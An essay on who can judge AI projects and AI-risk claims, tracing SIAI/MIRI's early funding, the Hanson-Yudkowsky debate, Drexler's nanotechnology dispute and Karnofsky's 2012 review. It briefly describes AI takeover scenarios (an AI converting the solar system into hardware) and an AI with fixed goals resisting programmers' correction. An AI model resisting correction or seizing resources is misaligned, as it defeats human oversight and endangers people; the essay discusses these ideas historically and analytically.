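# Who is qualified to judge AI projects and AI risk claims

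## What has to be judged, and which kinds of expertise bear on it

Since about 2000, people who plan to build very capable AI and people who warn against it have asked others to accept claims that few can check. The dispute over who is qualified to judge those claims began among enthusiasts on mailing lists and now includes AI companies, governments, professional forecasters and the public. It covers both whether a project's plan is sound and whether a claimed danger is real.

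An early, small case shows most of the difficulty. Suppose a donor at the start of 2003 is deciding whether to fund Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, after reading his *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He explains there that the couple who paid for his research can no longer afford it and that a stopgap gift will support him for four months from November. His old fellowship paid $24,000 a year plus free housing, and he thinks $32,000 would replace it. The sum is modest, but the plan is to build an AI that improves itself until it surpasses human beings, and his institute holds that a badly built one could kill everyone.

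The institute was the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, with the stated mission to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When it gained charity status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to build the AI as well as to study the problem. The Institute was very small. *SIAI Fundraising*, a later review of its tax filings, shows that its grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky. In May 2004 its executive director, Emerson (2004), still counted only two confirmed members of the future development team in *The SIAI Voice*, and thanked donors for gifts that ranged from $10 a month to $7,000. He sent that bulletin to SL4, a mailing list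 on superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and the use of technology to go beyond human limits, whose readers were the closest the Institute had to an informed public.

Three terms run through everything they argued about. *Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans even after it becomes far more capable than they are. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, ruled out any solution that depends on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because such a solution would fail in the long run. A *seed AI* is a starting program meant to improve its own design repeatedly until it exceeds human intelligence: it rewrites itself, the better version rewrites itself again, and so on. A *hard takeoff* is a very fast rise, over days or weeks, from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. (Yudkowsky's own glossary has "days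 or hours".)

The feared failure doesn't require the AI to be malicious. In one scenario, which Yudkowsky recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware for the job, killing humanity in the process.

### Three claims in one request

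A donor who agrees to fund an AI project accepts different kinds of claims, and someone who can check one kind may be unable to check the others.

The technical claim is that the design would work. *Creating Friendly AI*, for instance, proposes that the AI should hold its goals as probable hypotheses about what is Friendly, not as correct by definition. Such an AI could take a programmer's correction as evidence and so would have a reason to accept it, whereas an AI that was certain of its goals would have a motive to resist any change to them. Yudkowsky also predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI. Anyone checking these claims, including whether the arrangement would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification, needs to know programming, cognitive science and some theory of how goals produce decisions.

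The strategic claim is about who should build such a thing, how openly, and under what rules. In the thread that followed the 2002 appeal, Sandberg argued for openness from an early stage, because people tend to accept a technology that its makers develop in plain view. Emerson reported the Institute's rule that it would not start a project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, because he thought safe AI would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology more than nanotechnology would reduce the dangers of AI. Programming skill is little help in judging such questions, which call for knowledge of how competitors, regulators and a frightened public behave.

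Even complete knowledge of that kind wouldn't settle the whole strategic claim, because the claim includes value judgements. Yudkowsky suggested that people may prefer a 95% chance of running a 90% existential risk to the certainty of running a 20% one, because the first option comes with an alleged 5% chance of avoiding the risk. He is right that the first option is riskier, since 0.95 × 0.90 is 0.855, more than four times 0.20. But the calculation doesn't settle who may accept a 20% risk on behalf of six billion people, or what benefit would make it worth accepting.

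Yudkowsky thought that much of this apparent conflict over values would turn out to be disagreement about facts. For example, he reasonably treated "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a prediction that could be false. But he put it on the same list as the statement that it is morally unacceptable to impose any single underlying moral rule, and it is hard to see what observation could confirm or refute that statement.

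The risk claim is about how likely catastrophe is. It overlaps with the technical claim, but the donor can accept either one without the other. The donor might think Yudkowsky's design is hopeless but the danger is real, which would be a reason to fund somebody else. Or the donor might admire the design but think the danger is remote, because nobody will come close to building a seed AI for a century.

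Anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe has to combine several guesses: that someone builds a seed AI, that it then takes off quickly, that nobody can correct it in time, and that its goals are bad. If each has a probability of one half, given the ones before it, the product is about 6%. If each has a probability of nine tenths, the product is about 66%. Two people who differ moderately at every step can therefore reach very different estimates, and no single discipline covers all the steps.

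The word "conservative" makes it easy to confuse an engineering assumption with a forecast. Yudkowsky explained his use of the word with the example of a toll bridge. A conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. His table of conservative assumptions for Friendly AI includes a hard takeoff and the motto "Get it right the first time". In the engineering sense, a hard takeoff is something the design should be able to withstand, and assuming it is not evidence that it will happen. Yudkowsky also believed that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but that is a forecast and needs its own support, so a donor could find the engineering assumption prudent and the forecast unproven.

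### Doing the work and talking about it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002), by two sociologists at Cardiff University, offers the most useful vocabulary for sorting the possible judges. It starts with their own field. A sociologist who sets out to study a science begins with no expertise in it. With effort he may acquire *interactional expertise*, enough to talk interestingly with the scientists and analyse what they do. He rarely acquires *contributory expertise*, enough to contribute to the science itself.

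Harry Collins spent about a decade, from the mid-1990s, among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus, but he could discuss the physics. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes a test in which a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a specialist, then sent the disguised answers to nine others in the field. Seven of the nine could not tell which answers were Collins's, and the other two picked him as the physicist.

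In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Collins and Evans proposed that a person who has learned only the talk of a field can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and they think it needs some modification. Collins points out that peer reviewers and the managers of large technical projects are in a similar position to his own, and people rely on their judgement all the time.

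For the donor this is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that one can learn to judge technical work without being able to do it. A later, more elaborate test was less encouraging. In 2015 Collins and several groups answered eight new questions, and gravitational-wave physicists marked the disguised answers out of 32. Their fellow specialists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. When two social scientists without that background marked the answers, every group scored between 17 and 20. The groups were very small and Collins ran the test himself, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Still, the physicists rated the specialists well above colleagues in the same department, and the least informed markers did not detect that difference.

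That result fits Collins and Evans's claim in the 2002 paper that, outside their own specialisms, scientists have nothing special to offer to technical decisions and belong with the rest of the citizenry. The claim is less harsh than it sounds, because Collins and Evans distinguish people by relevant experience, not by certificates. Their standard example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills in 1986. The farmers knew things about sheep and rainwater on those hills that the government's scientists did not, and the scientists were reluctant to listen.

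The same example shows that having expertise is different from having a right to a say. Suppose that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the owners' right to a say, while the farmers kept all the expertise. Likewise, a person with no technical knowledge may have a strong claim to a say in the strategic question about AI, because the outcome affects her life too, but no claim to be believed about goal systems.

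Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them* (2026), also distinguishes scientists from experts. Scientists can report what they know, but their facts do not imply any particular course of action. Experts, in his sense, are the people whom others ask "what should we do?" If the problem is routine, a specialist can answer by applying known rules, as a pilot does. If there is uncertainty or a conflict of values, Grundmann thinks specialists are of little help, and the client needs an advisor, who weighs the considerations and recommends something. In the 2002 appeal, Yudkowsky was both the specialist who had written the theory and the advisor who recommended funding it, and the money was for him.

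### A machine nobody had built

All of these distinctions depend on there being people who do the work in question, and in 2003 there were none, because no seed AI existed. LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that opened in 2009, still listed none in its entry on the subject. The closest precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could rewrite other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. Yudkowsky called it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though one without general intelligence. He had read Lenat's papers but had never managed to find the code.

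So nobody had contributory expertise in seed AI. If Collins and Evans are right, interactional expertise was not really available either. On their account, a group's language grows out of its practices, and someone who has only the language must keep it current by talking to those who do the work. Collins found in 2015 that he had marked the physicists wrong on a question about underground detectors because his own answer was ten years out of date. SL4 had a language, and the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* runs to more than forty pages, but there was no practice to correct it. A reader fluent in that language had therefore shown familiarity with Yudkowsky's theory, not with seed AIs. The theory could still have been right, but fluency in its language was no evidence for it.

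The only expertise left was in related subjects, which Collins and Evans call *referred expertise*. They consider it valuable in the manager of a scientific project who once did hands-on work in a related science. But it is hard to say which subjects are related to a machine that does not exist. Conventional AI programming is an obvious candidate, and one could also argue for mathematical logic, evolutionary psychology or the history of dangerous technologies. Collins and Evans say that one must choose the relevant field before choosing the experts within it, and they admit they have almost nothing to say about how to choose the field. That gap is harmless in most disputes because everyone agrees on the field, but much of this dispute was about which field was relevant.

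No one could expect to learn by trial and error, either. People judge best when they repeat a task and soon find out whether they were right, but a hard takeoff would allow only one attempt. The philosopher Alvin Goldman tells non-experts to look at track records, among other things, but the donor had none in this task to consult. Collins and Evans distinguish sciences in which the specialists will eventually agree from sciences of one-off historical trends, such as the study of global warming, in which no agreement is in sight. Uncertainty grows further when the outcome depends on what people decide to do about it. AI risk belongs in the second group, and its outcome depends on such decisions. Decisions still have deadlines, and Yudkowsky's stopgap money ran out at the end of February.

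People disagree about who should judge. Self-taught specialists have said that anyone who studies the arguments closely enough can, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. Others would rely on established scientists and the usual signs of professional standing. In line with this view, Finney replied to the 2002 appeal by advising Yudkowsky to get a degree. Those who stress that everyone bears the risk want the public to have a say, and Hibbard (2003) argued on SL4, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that the Institute had overlooked the political process. A later proposal is to ask superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, who usually don't specialize in the subject. Some would bring in experts from other fields, who know things about dangerous technologies and human institutions that AI researchers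 may not.

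## The case for judging the argument, not the credentials

In November 2002, Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on encryption software, gave Yudkowsky tactical reasons to get a degree. He wrote that it would bring credibility and make funding easier to get, because credentials often count for more than the quality of ideas, which he thought was sad. He did not suggest that a university would improve Yudkowsky's theory.

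Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, based his refusal on a general account of how scientists change their minds. He argued that they accept a new theory once it has experimental evidence, however many people it annoys. Without an experiment, they may reject an unwelcome theory even if the existing evidence clearly favours it, because the dispute is decided by status, and a Nobel laureate's verbal dismissal outweighs any amount of mathematics. Yudkowsky thought the problem was much worse in AI than in physics or chemistry, because AI had almost no evidence and its leading figures were the people who had won earlier arguments. He put his chance of persuading academic AI researchers to accept his theory at effectively zero.

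Even if he spent four or eight years earning a doctorate, sceptics would therefore still reject his ideas, either by asking for experimental proof or by calling him just another guy with a PhD. The case for seed AI rested on the theory. People would read his paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, "and either you get it or you don't". Those who got it wouldn't care who wrote it, and a degree would not win over the rest. If the Institute ever needed someone with a doctorate, it could recruit one.

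Yudkowsky was also concerned about the time a degree would take. He had set 2008 as his goal for the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human AI would transform the world, though Finney had never found that date credible. Yudkowsky asked whether he could have the six years back if a working theory of Friendly AI suddenly became urgent in 2008. No such urgency arose that year, so he would have had time for the degree.

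Yudkowsky is right that a reader who can check every step of an argument doesn't need the author's CV. Mathematicians accept correct proofs from unknown people. But *Levels of Organization* presented a theory of how minds work, and Yudkowsky accepted that the only way to get the evidence for it was to build a working AI. In a hard takeoff, it would then be too late to correct mistakes. A donor in 2003 therefore had to decide before that evidence existed, when, on Yudkowsky's account, people judge badly. He gave no reason to think that the people who "got it" were exempt.

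### What Drexler's doctorate showed

Finney had cited Eric Drexler as someone who got a degree because he had to, but Yudkowsky saw Drexler's case as a main reason not to get one. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, devices that would build almost anything by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. Drexler earned a doctorate from MIT in 1991 and turned his thesis into a technical book, *Nanosystems*. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, this helped Drexler "not one bit", since the people who had mocked nanotechnology without providing numbers went on doing so. Yudkowsky allowed that one or two people who had sincerely wanted to see a degree might have changed their minds. The best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, whose arguments Yudkowsky called purely intuitive and clearly wrong.

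A year later the two men debated assemblers in four letters in a chemistry magazine, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom, and that such fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his devices would position whole reactive molecules, and that enzymes work without fingers too. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nothing can make steel or a silicon crystal, and asked what would do their job in a dry machine. Drexler said that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and that control of position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and he had never seen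 a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

Smalley offered no calculations, which fits Yudkowsky's complaint. But he asked a specific question that a chemist would want answered, and Drexler replied mostly with general principles and references to *Nanosystems*. Smalley ended by telling Drexler "you don't get it", and Yudkowsky had used almost the same phrase about his own readers.

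The example also needs Drexler to have been right, and nobody had established that. The New Atlantis (2004) maintained that no one had sustained a scientific case against him in a dozen years, but a theory can go unrefuted because nobody has tested it. A US National Research Council committee examined the feasibility of such manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). In a passage quoted in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the committee found the reliability of these systems very difficult to predict and saw no experiments that would support a prediction. The case therefore shows that an untested theory met resistance, but not that a correct theory was rejected because an opponent had a Nobel Prize.

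Drexler's case is also a poor test of the degree's value. His MIT doctorate was in molecular nanotechnology and his supervisor, Minsky, worked in AI, so a chemist who doubted the chemistry had little reason to be impressed. Not everyone ignored Drexler. Smalley wrote that *Engines of Creation* had started his own work in nanotechnology, and *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a report by Nelson and Shipbaugh for the research organisation RAND, favoured an objective study of feasibility. Still, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that academics gave the subject little explicit attention. Yudkowsky may well have been right that the doctorate helped Drexler very little, but the reason could have been either status or the chemistry.

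In *Drexler and Smalley on nanotech*, a reader of the letters called Ontoplankton asked a physics forum whether anyone could assess the claims, and added "I'm confused." He had both arguments in front of him and was still confused, so advice to judge the argument and ignore the credentials was no use to him.

### Whether the missing degree is the real objection

Six years after the exchange with Finney, Yudkowsky argued in *Is That Your True Rejection?* that people ask for a PhD to justify a rejection they have already made. They hear about superintelligence, match it to "science fiction" or "end-of-the-world cult", and reject it at once. They look for a reason only when someone asks why, and the missing degree is an easy one to find. He noted that nobody raised his lack of a degree when he wrote about human rationality. He suspected it would take roughly a Nobel Prize for credentials alone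 to override a stranger's first impression.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a fuller version, in which Yudkowsky adds the Institute's own experience. Some critics said they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, so it became involved in OpenCog, a software project. Others complained that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it made a professor, Ben Goertzel, its director of research. Neither step changed much. Its credibility did seem to rise through association with famous people, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who gave money, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who joined the board. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the stated objections were often not the real ones. It also suggests that some of the Institute's supporters were judging the person rather than the idea.

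The economist Robin Hanson commented that a skeptic need not have a single true objection. Whether someone has a PhD, whether people with PhDs have reviewed the claims, and what they concluded can each move an estimate a little. That seems right, and it weakens the essay considerably, because a missing degree can be a real reason for doubt without being decisive.

Other readers argued about how a doctorate affects a person's ideas. A commenter called poke thought formal training would have made Yudkowsky more cautious. Another said that science students build detailed models, test them and watch them fail nine times out of ten, and that with such training Yudkowsky's ideas "would actually get better". A doctoral student in computer vision replied that he spent most of his days programming screen widgets for sociologists.

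A shorter comment on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if doctoral training makes people less likely to hold a belief, someone who still holds it afterwards gives an outsider stronger evidence for it. Suppose one in ten believers in a false theory still believe it after training, compared with five in ten believers in a true one. A believer who has completed the training then raises the odds that the theory is true fivefold. Those figures are invented, and if the computer vision student's experience is typical, the real effect is close to nothing. But the degree's value as evidence depends on the ratio between those two rates, which Yudkowsky did not discuss.

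### Judging people by eye

Yudkowsky also thought that relying on credentials let the wrong people in. *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a lunch at an early conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The man sitting next to him ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation, had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, and probably earned at least three times as much. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, he learned that the man was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody had to pass any test to start an AGI project.

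He rated the typical researcher at such conferences above the average scientist but below the top names in mainstream AI, and he attributed this to self-selection. In the early days John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took on the whole problem because no one knew how hard it was. By 2008, he argued, people of that calibre could see the difficulty and worked on something else, so the field was left to people who could not see it. This explanation is plausible and gives donors a good reason not to treat a title and a budget as proof of competence.

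In place of credentials, Yudkowsky judged researchers by how they talked and wrote, and explicitly not by what they had accomplished. He made an exception for anyone who spoke "fluent Bayesian", meaning they reasoned easily about probability and evidence. He admitted that only a person of sufficient ability can see such differences, so a donor who can't judge the theory can't judge the theorist this way either. This method is also far from the 2002 position that the idea should matter and the person should not.

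Yudkowsky's standard for researchers depends on how AI gets built. If it takes a few deep insights, a handful of exceptional people matter enormously, as the Institute's recruitment page for seed AI programmers assumed. A commenter named James expected AGI to come instead from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search, in which case fifty ordinary graduates would be worth more than one genius. Yudkowsky also thought a mob of ordinary researchers might succeed by accumulating lucky tricks, and he feared that outcome.

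### When to overrule the experts

Yudkowsky developed the position most fully in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued against deferring to experts merely because they are experts, or because most people who think they know better are wrong. He proposed looking at incentives before deferring. An outsider should expect to find no mistakes where many capable people would profit from finding them, as in the share prices of large companies, but obvious mistakes can last for years where nobody gains by being right.

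One of his examples was the Bank of Japan, which he had believed was creating too little money. He thought its governors did not suffer personally for a bad policy. Another was his wife's winter depression. Ordinary light boxes had not helped, and he could find no study of much stronger light, so he hung more than a hundred bulbs in their home. He reports that it worked.

This improves on "either you get it or you don't", because someone who can't follow the technical argument can still ask what the experts gain by being right. But both examples are easier to check than claims about AI. On Japan, he was siding with some economists against others, and the bank changed course within a few years, so people could see what happened. With the bulbs, he could find out within a winter, for a few hundred dollars, whether he was wrong. The book advises running experiments and placing bets, but a donor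 weighing claims about a hard takeoff can do little of either. AI researchers' poor incentives to think about catastrophe give the donor a reason to discount their silence, but are not evidence that a particular critic is right.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson, who had spent nine years as a computer researcher before turning to economics, debated hard takeoff with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in late 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and was already worth thinking about. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10%.

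Both men thought there was something wrong with leaving the disagreement unresolved. They accepted the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same prior beliefs must have equal estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on.

Yudkowsky used a coin example to show why the theorem doesn't apply to real people. You have evidence that favours heads by four to one, so you announce 80%. Someone with separate evidence hears this and answers 25%, or odds of one to three. If she took your evidence at face value, her own must favour tails by twelve to one, and you should move to 25% as well. But she may think you overrate your evidence and count it as only two to one. Her own then favours tails by six to one, and if you are sure that your four to one was fair, you should say 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which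 would be right if she had ignored your evidence.) The two of you are now arguing about how far each can trust his or her own judgement. Yudkowsky conceded that at that level the discussion "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

Hanson thought nearly all AI researchers and growth economists would reject the speed of growth that Yudkowsky predicted. He asked what Yudkowsky knew that they didn't, and why, if he had such revolutionary clues, he couldn't tell them. Someone who cannot explain his reasons to informed listeners should at least suspect that he is overconfident.

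Yudkowsky answered that lasting disagreements tend to rest on things that are hard to put into words, such as intuitions or professional habits. He listed three grounds on which you might hold out: the other side clearly has flawed arguments, clearly hasn't absorbed yours, or clearly trusts itself too much. He added that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson replied that these grounds are not enough alone. If the other person knew that you held out only when one of these grounds clearly applied, they would take your persistence as evidence that it did and give way. So you must also assume that they don't believe this about you.

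Hanson's second objection was that it is far too easy to invent new theories and concepts, so people should show that a new one works on familiar problems before they apply it to distant ones. When companies asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the far future, he said yes, but told them to test the markets on questions with many similar forecasts over a short time. His own doubts about a hard takeoff drew on the economics of growth, whose concepts thousands of researchers had tried out over decades. Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had worked out himself and that few others had adopted.

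Yudkowsky agreed that untested concepts often fail, but he thought well-tested ones could also fail when the underlying causes change. For example, the data behind Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fit a law based on the passing of years, on rising investment, or on engineers who think at a certain speed. Nobody needs to choose among these laws while the engineers are human. Once the engineers are programs running on the chips they design, the three laws give different forecasts, and the old data cannot show which is right.

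Yudkowsky then applied Hanson's standard to Hanson's own model of growth with machine intelligence, which left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions are fatal. Hanson replied that he had used one of the simplest standard models, in which productivity rises with practice and a single quantity stands for all labour, including its speed. That is a reason to start with the model, but it doesn't give a rule for deciding when a model has gone beyond what has been tested, so Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point. But he had shown only that both models were shaky, which should make everyone, including him, less certain.

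The two also disagreed about who could referee. Hanson said that most readers of the blog could not tell which model was better tested, but that specialists in economic growth could. Yudkowsky wouldn't necessarily trust them, because all their experience was of human beings. Hanson suggested a colleague, Garrett Jones, who turned out to have read and liked Hanson's paper. Yudkowsky said he avoided citing the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman in his support because he had already influenced Cheeseman's opinions. Few people outside the two men's circles knew the question well enough to judge it.

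Hanson also objected on practical grounds that avoiding standard credentials was about the worst way to convince a wide audience. Yudkowsky regarded Friendly AI as above all a mathematical problem, which good public relations could not solve. Hanson answered that if most AI developers came to believe the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky said, many would work on it and hold back until they had a solution. This objection holds even if Yudkowsky was right about everything technical.

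### Understanding without agreeing

Hanson is an awkward case for the formula of 2002. He had the training to follow the arguments, read them closely and debated them for a month, but he wasn't persuaded. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that in September 2019 he still thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk. He didn't persuade believers in the danger either, as a later reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, shows. Either Hanson understood the theory, and understanding it isn't enough to produce agreement, or a month of study isn't enough for even a well-prepared reader to understand it, in which case the donor of 2003 had no chance of doing so.

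One could try to separate understanding from agreement by asking each side to restate the other's view. Without such a test, a proponent can always blame disagreement on a failure to understand. Hanson and Yudkowsky tried it, but Yudkowsky wrote that one of Hanson's summaries did not represent his views "even poorly", and he expected that his own summary of Hanson's views might be mostly wrong.

A crank can repeat the reasoning of 2002 word for word, saying that the experts decide by status, that the decisive evidence isn't in, and that critics would only find a different objection if he had a degree. Yudkowsky's account of the AGI conferences implies that very confident people with unworkable designs were common there. He also wrote that comparing himself with them when he was young had left him "way too impressed" with himself. None of this makes Yudkowsky a crank, but a donor who wants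 to tell the difference needs evidence that doesn't depend on the donor's own grasp of the theory, such as the endorsements and results that Holden Karnofsky looked for when he reviewed the Institute in 2012.

### What later support vindicates

But the warning later caught on among people with the best credentials in the field. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dismissing the idea in 2002 because its advocate had no degree would have meant dismissing something that both researchers later took seriously.

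That counts against using credentials to decide which ideas deserve a hearing. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, since the signatories could be mistaken, and people who cite their support as vindication are relying on credentials too. Hinton's change of mind fits Yudkowsky's theory of science fairly well. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. Two decades of argument had persuaded few of his colleagues, but working systems changed his mind before anyone had built a seed AI.

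The support for Yudkowsky's warning does not extend to his design for AI. When someone asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not", because he thought it was bad not to know how one's AI worked. In 2008 he listed running the best neural networks on a very large computer among the ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The systems that alarmed Hinton came from a similar plan. Their builders' poor understanding of them may well make them dangerous, as Yudkowsky feared, but it also means that a donor who backed his route to AI in 2003 chose one that the field did not take.

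Hinton and Bengio did not endorse the Institute's original strategy of building the AI itself. By March 2023, Yudkowsky was calling in *Time* for a worldwide halt to training large new AI systems.

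## The case for credentials, endorsements and results

In October 2004, readers of SL4 were again discussing how to support Yudkowsky's research. Robin Lee Powell thought Yudkowsky's lack of a doctorate pretty much closed the academic route. Jeff Medina (2004) disagreed, replying that many respected journals and conferences hide an author's name and credentials from reviewers, so a missing degree can't count against a paper. He thought a record of good work matters more for research posts than any particular degree, citing the physicist Freeman Dyson, who spent his career as a professor without a PhD. If Yudkowsky did need a doctorate, Medina argued, he could get one. Doctoral students receive stipends, universities outside the United States don't make them take courses, and a few universities award doctorates for work the applicant has already published.

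Finney had recommended a degree for tactical reasons. Medina's message goes further because it addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that academics without experimental evidence decide by status, which blind reviewers can't do because they don't know the author's status. They may still dislike the subject, and LessWrong readers were arguing about the worth of peer review again in 2010. But blind reviewers have to judge the paper, as Yudkowsky asked his readers to do, and outsiders who can't judge it can at least see the verdict.

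A donor who can't check an argument can ask whether people who can check it have done so, and whether its authors have done anything difficult that the donor can verify. The donor can use these tests without believing that a degree makes an argument sound.

### An argument nobody had written down

Before anyone can check an argument, somebody has to write it out. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that the Institute had not. He led OpenCog, the AGI project that the Institute had helped to fund, and had been its director of research. (He adds that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog, so an outsider who was impressed by the title would have read too much into it.)

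The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for this, so he assembled one from what he had read and heard. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into something with little respect for them. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans could hardly stop it. A hard takeoff from any design not provably Friendly would then probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

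He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He took the great changes in human values over time as a sign that those values were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but he expected AI to reach the level of a highly intelligent human gradually first, and he did not know how to estimate the odds of one after that. He wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and use the results to decide what to do next.

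Goertzel had an interest in the outcome, since commenters had been telling him that his project amounted to killing everybody. But an outsider can check his complaint without knowing anything about AI, by finding out whether the document exists, and he promised to revise the post if someone sent him a link. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's next director, debated him in writing in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of points on which they agreed.

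Goertzel couldn't satisfy outsiders either. In another post, from October 2010, he estimated that an AGI toddler would cost about $25 million over five years. Wealthy people liked the idea, he wrote, but if they asked an expert at their local university, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. His 900-page book on the design would not convince them. He needed a spectacular demonstration, and he couldn't build one without the money. A donor who required results first would have funded neither Goertzel's project nor the people warning against it.

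### People who ought to know better

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell in 2007, kept hearing from people who wanted him to evaluate the Institute, and in early 2011 he interviewed its staff. His notes show that he already accepted that unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly AI, if someone built it first, would do enormous good. He doubted that the Institute's work would help bring that about. But he knew so little about AI that he gave his own intuitions little weight and looked instead at the people who "ought to know better". The famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and those he knew personally rejected them for the same reasons he did.

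Karnofsky then asked for achievements, such as patents, publications or products that people would buy. He did not think Friendly AI strictly required any of these, but he thought people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into something impressive, and that trying to would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. The Institute answered that Yudkowsky had begun a programming language, Flare, which might have been impressive, but had dropped it as the wrong problem. It also worried that releasing general knowledge about building AGI could help someone else build an unsafe one first. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, and neither side pursued the point further.

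The Institute's caution makes sense if its beliefs are true. But a donor couldn't tell a cautious group with dangerous insights from a group with no insights, because both would publish equally little.

The Institute named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as its most impressive endorsers. Tallinn had spent several days asking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and had found none. In a phone call in May 2011, he was asked which of its papers or tools were likely to be useful, and he said that he knew little of its research output (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He valued the Institute mainly for pointing out the problem, which he had first heard about from the Institute. He added that, as a lifelong programmer, he could vouch that its people were very intelligent and immersed in the subject.

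Tallinn's endorsement has some value because he had met the team, which Karnofsky was struggling to evaluate. But a donor can learn from it only about the team's intelligence, not about its research, and Tallinn's belief in the danger was not independent of the group he was endorsing.

Tallinn also rejected the demand for products. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who wouldn't insist that the cure have other uses. The comparison misses Karnofsky's point, because a dying patient choosing between researchers would still want to know whether any of them had cured anything.

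Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. He was one of the informed people whose doubts Karnofsky took seriously.

### The review of 2012

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. The case for Friendly AI had always seemed to him to skip important steps, but for a long time he set his opinion aside, supposing that he misunderstood the case and that others were better qualified to argue. Supporters had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. By the time he wrote the post, he had read most of what the Institute had published and talked at length with its supporters and with sceptics who he believed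 understood the issues. Nobody had given him a clear answer, and he no longer set his own opinion aside.

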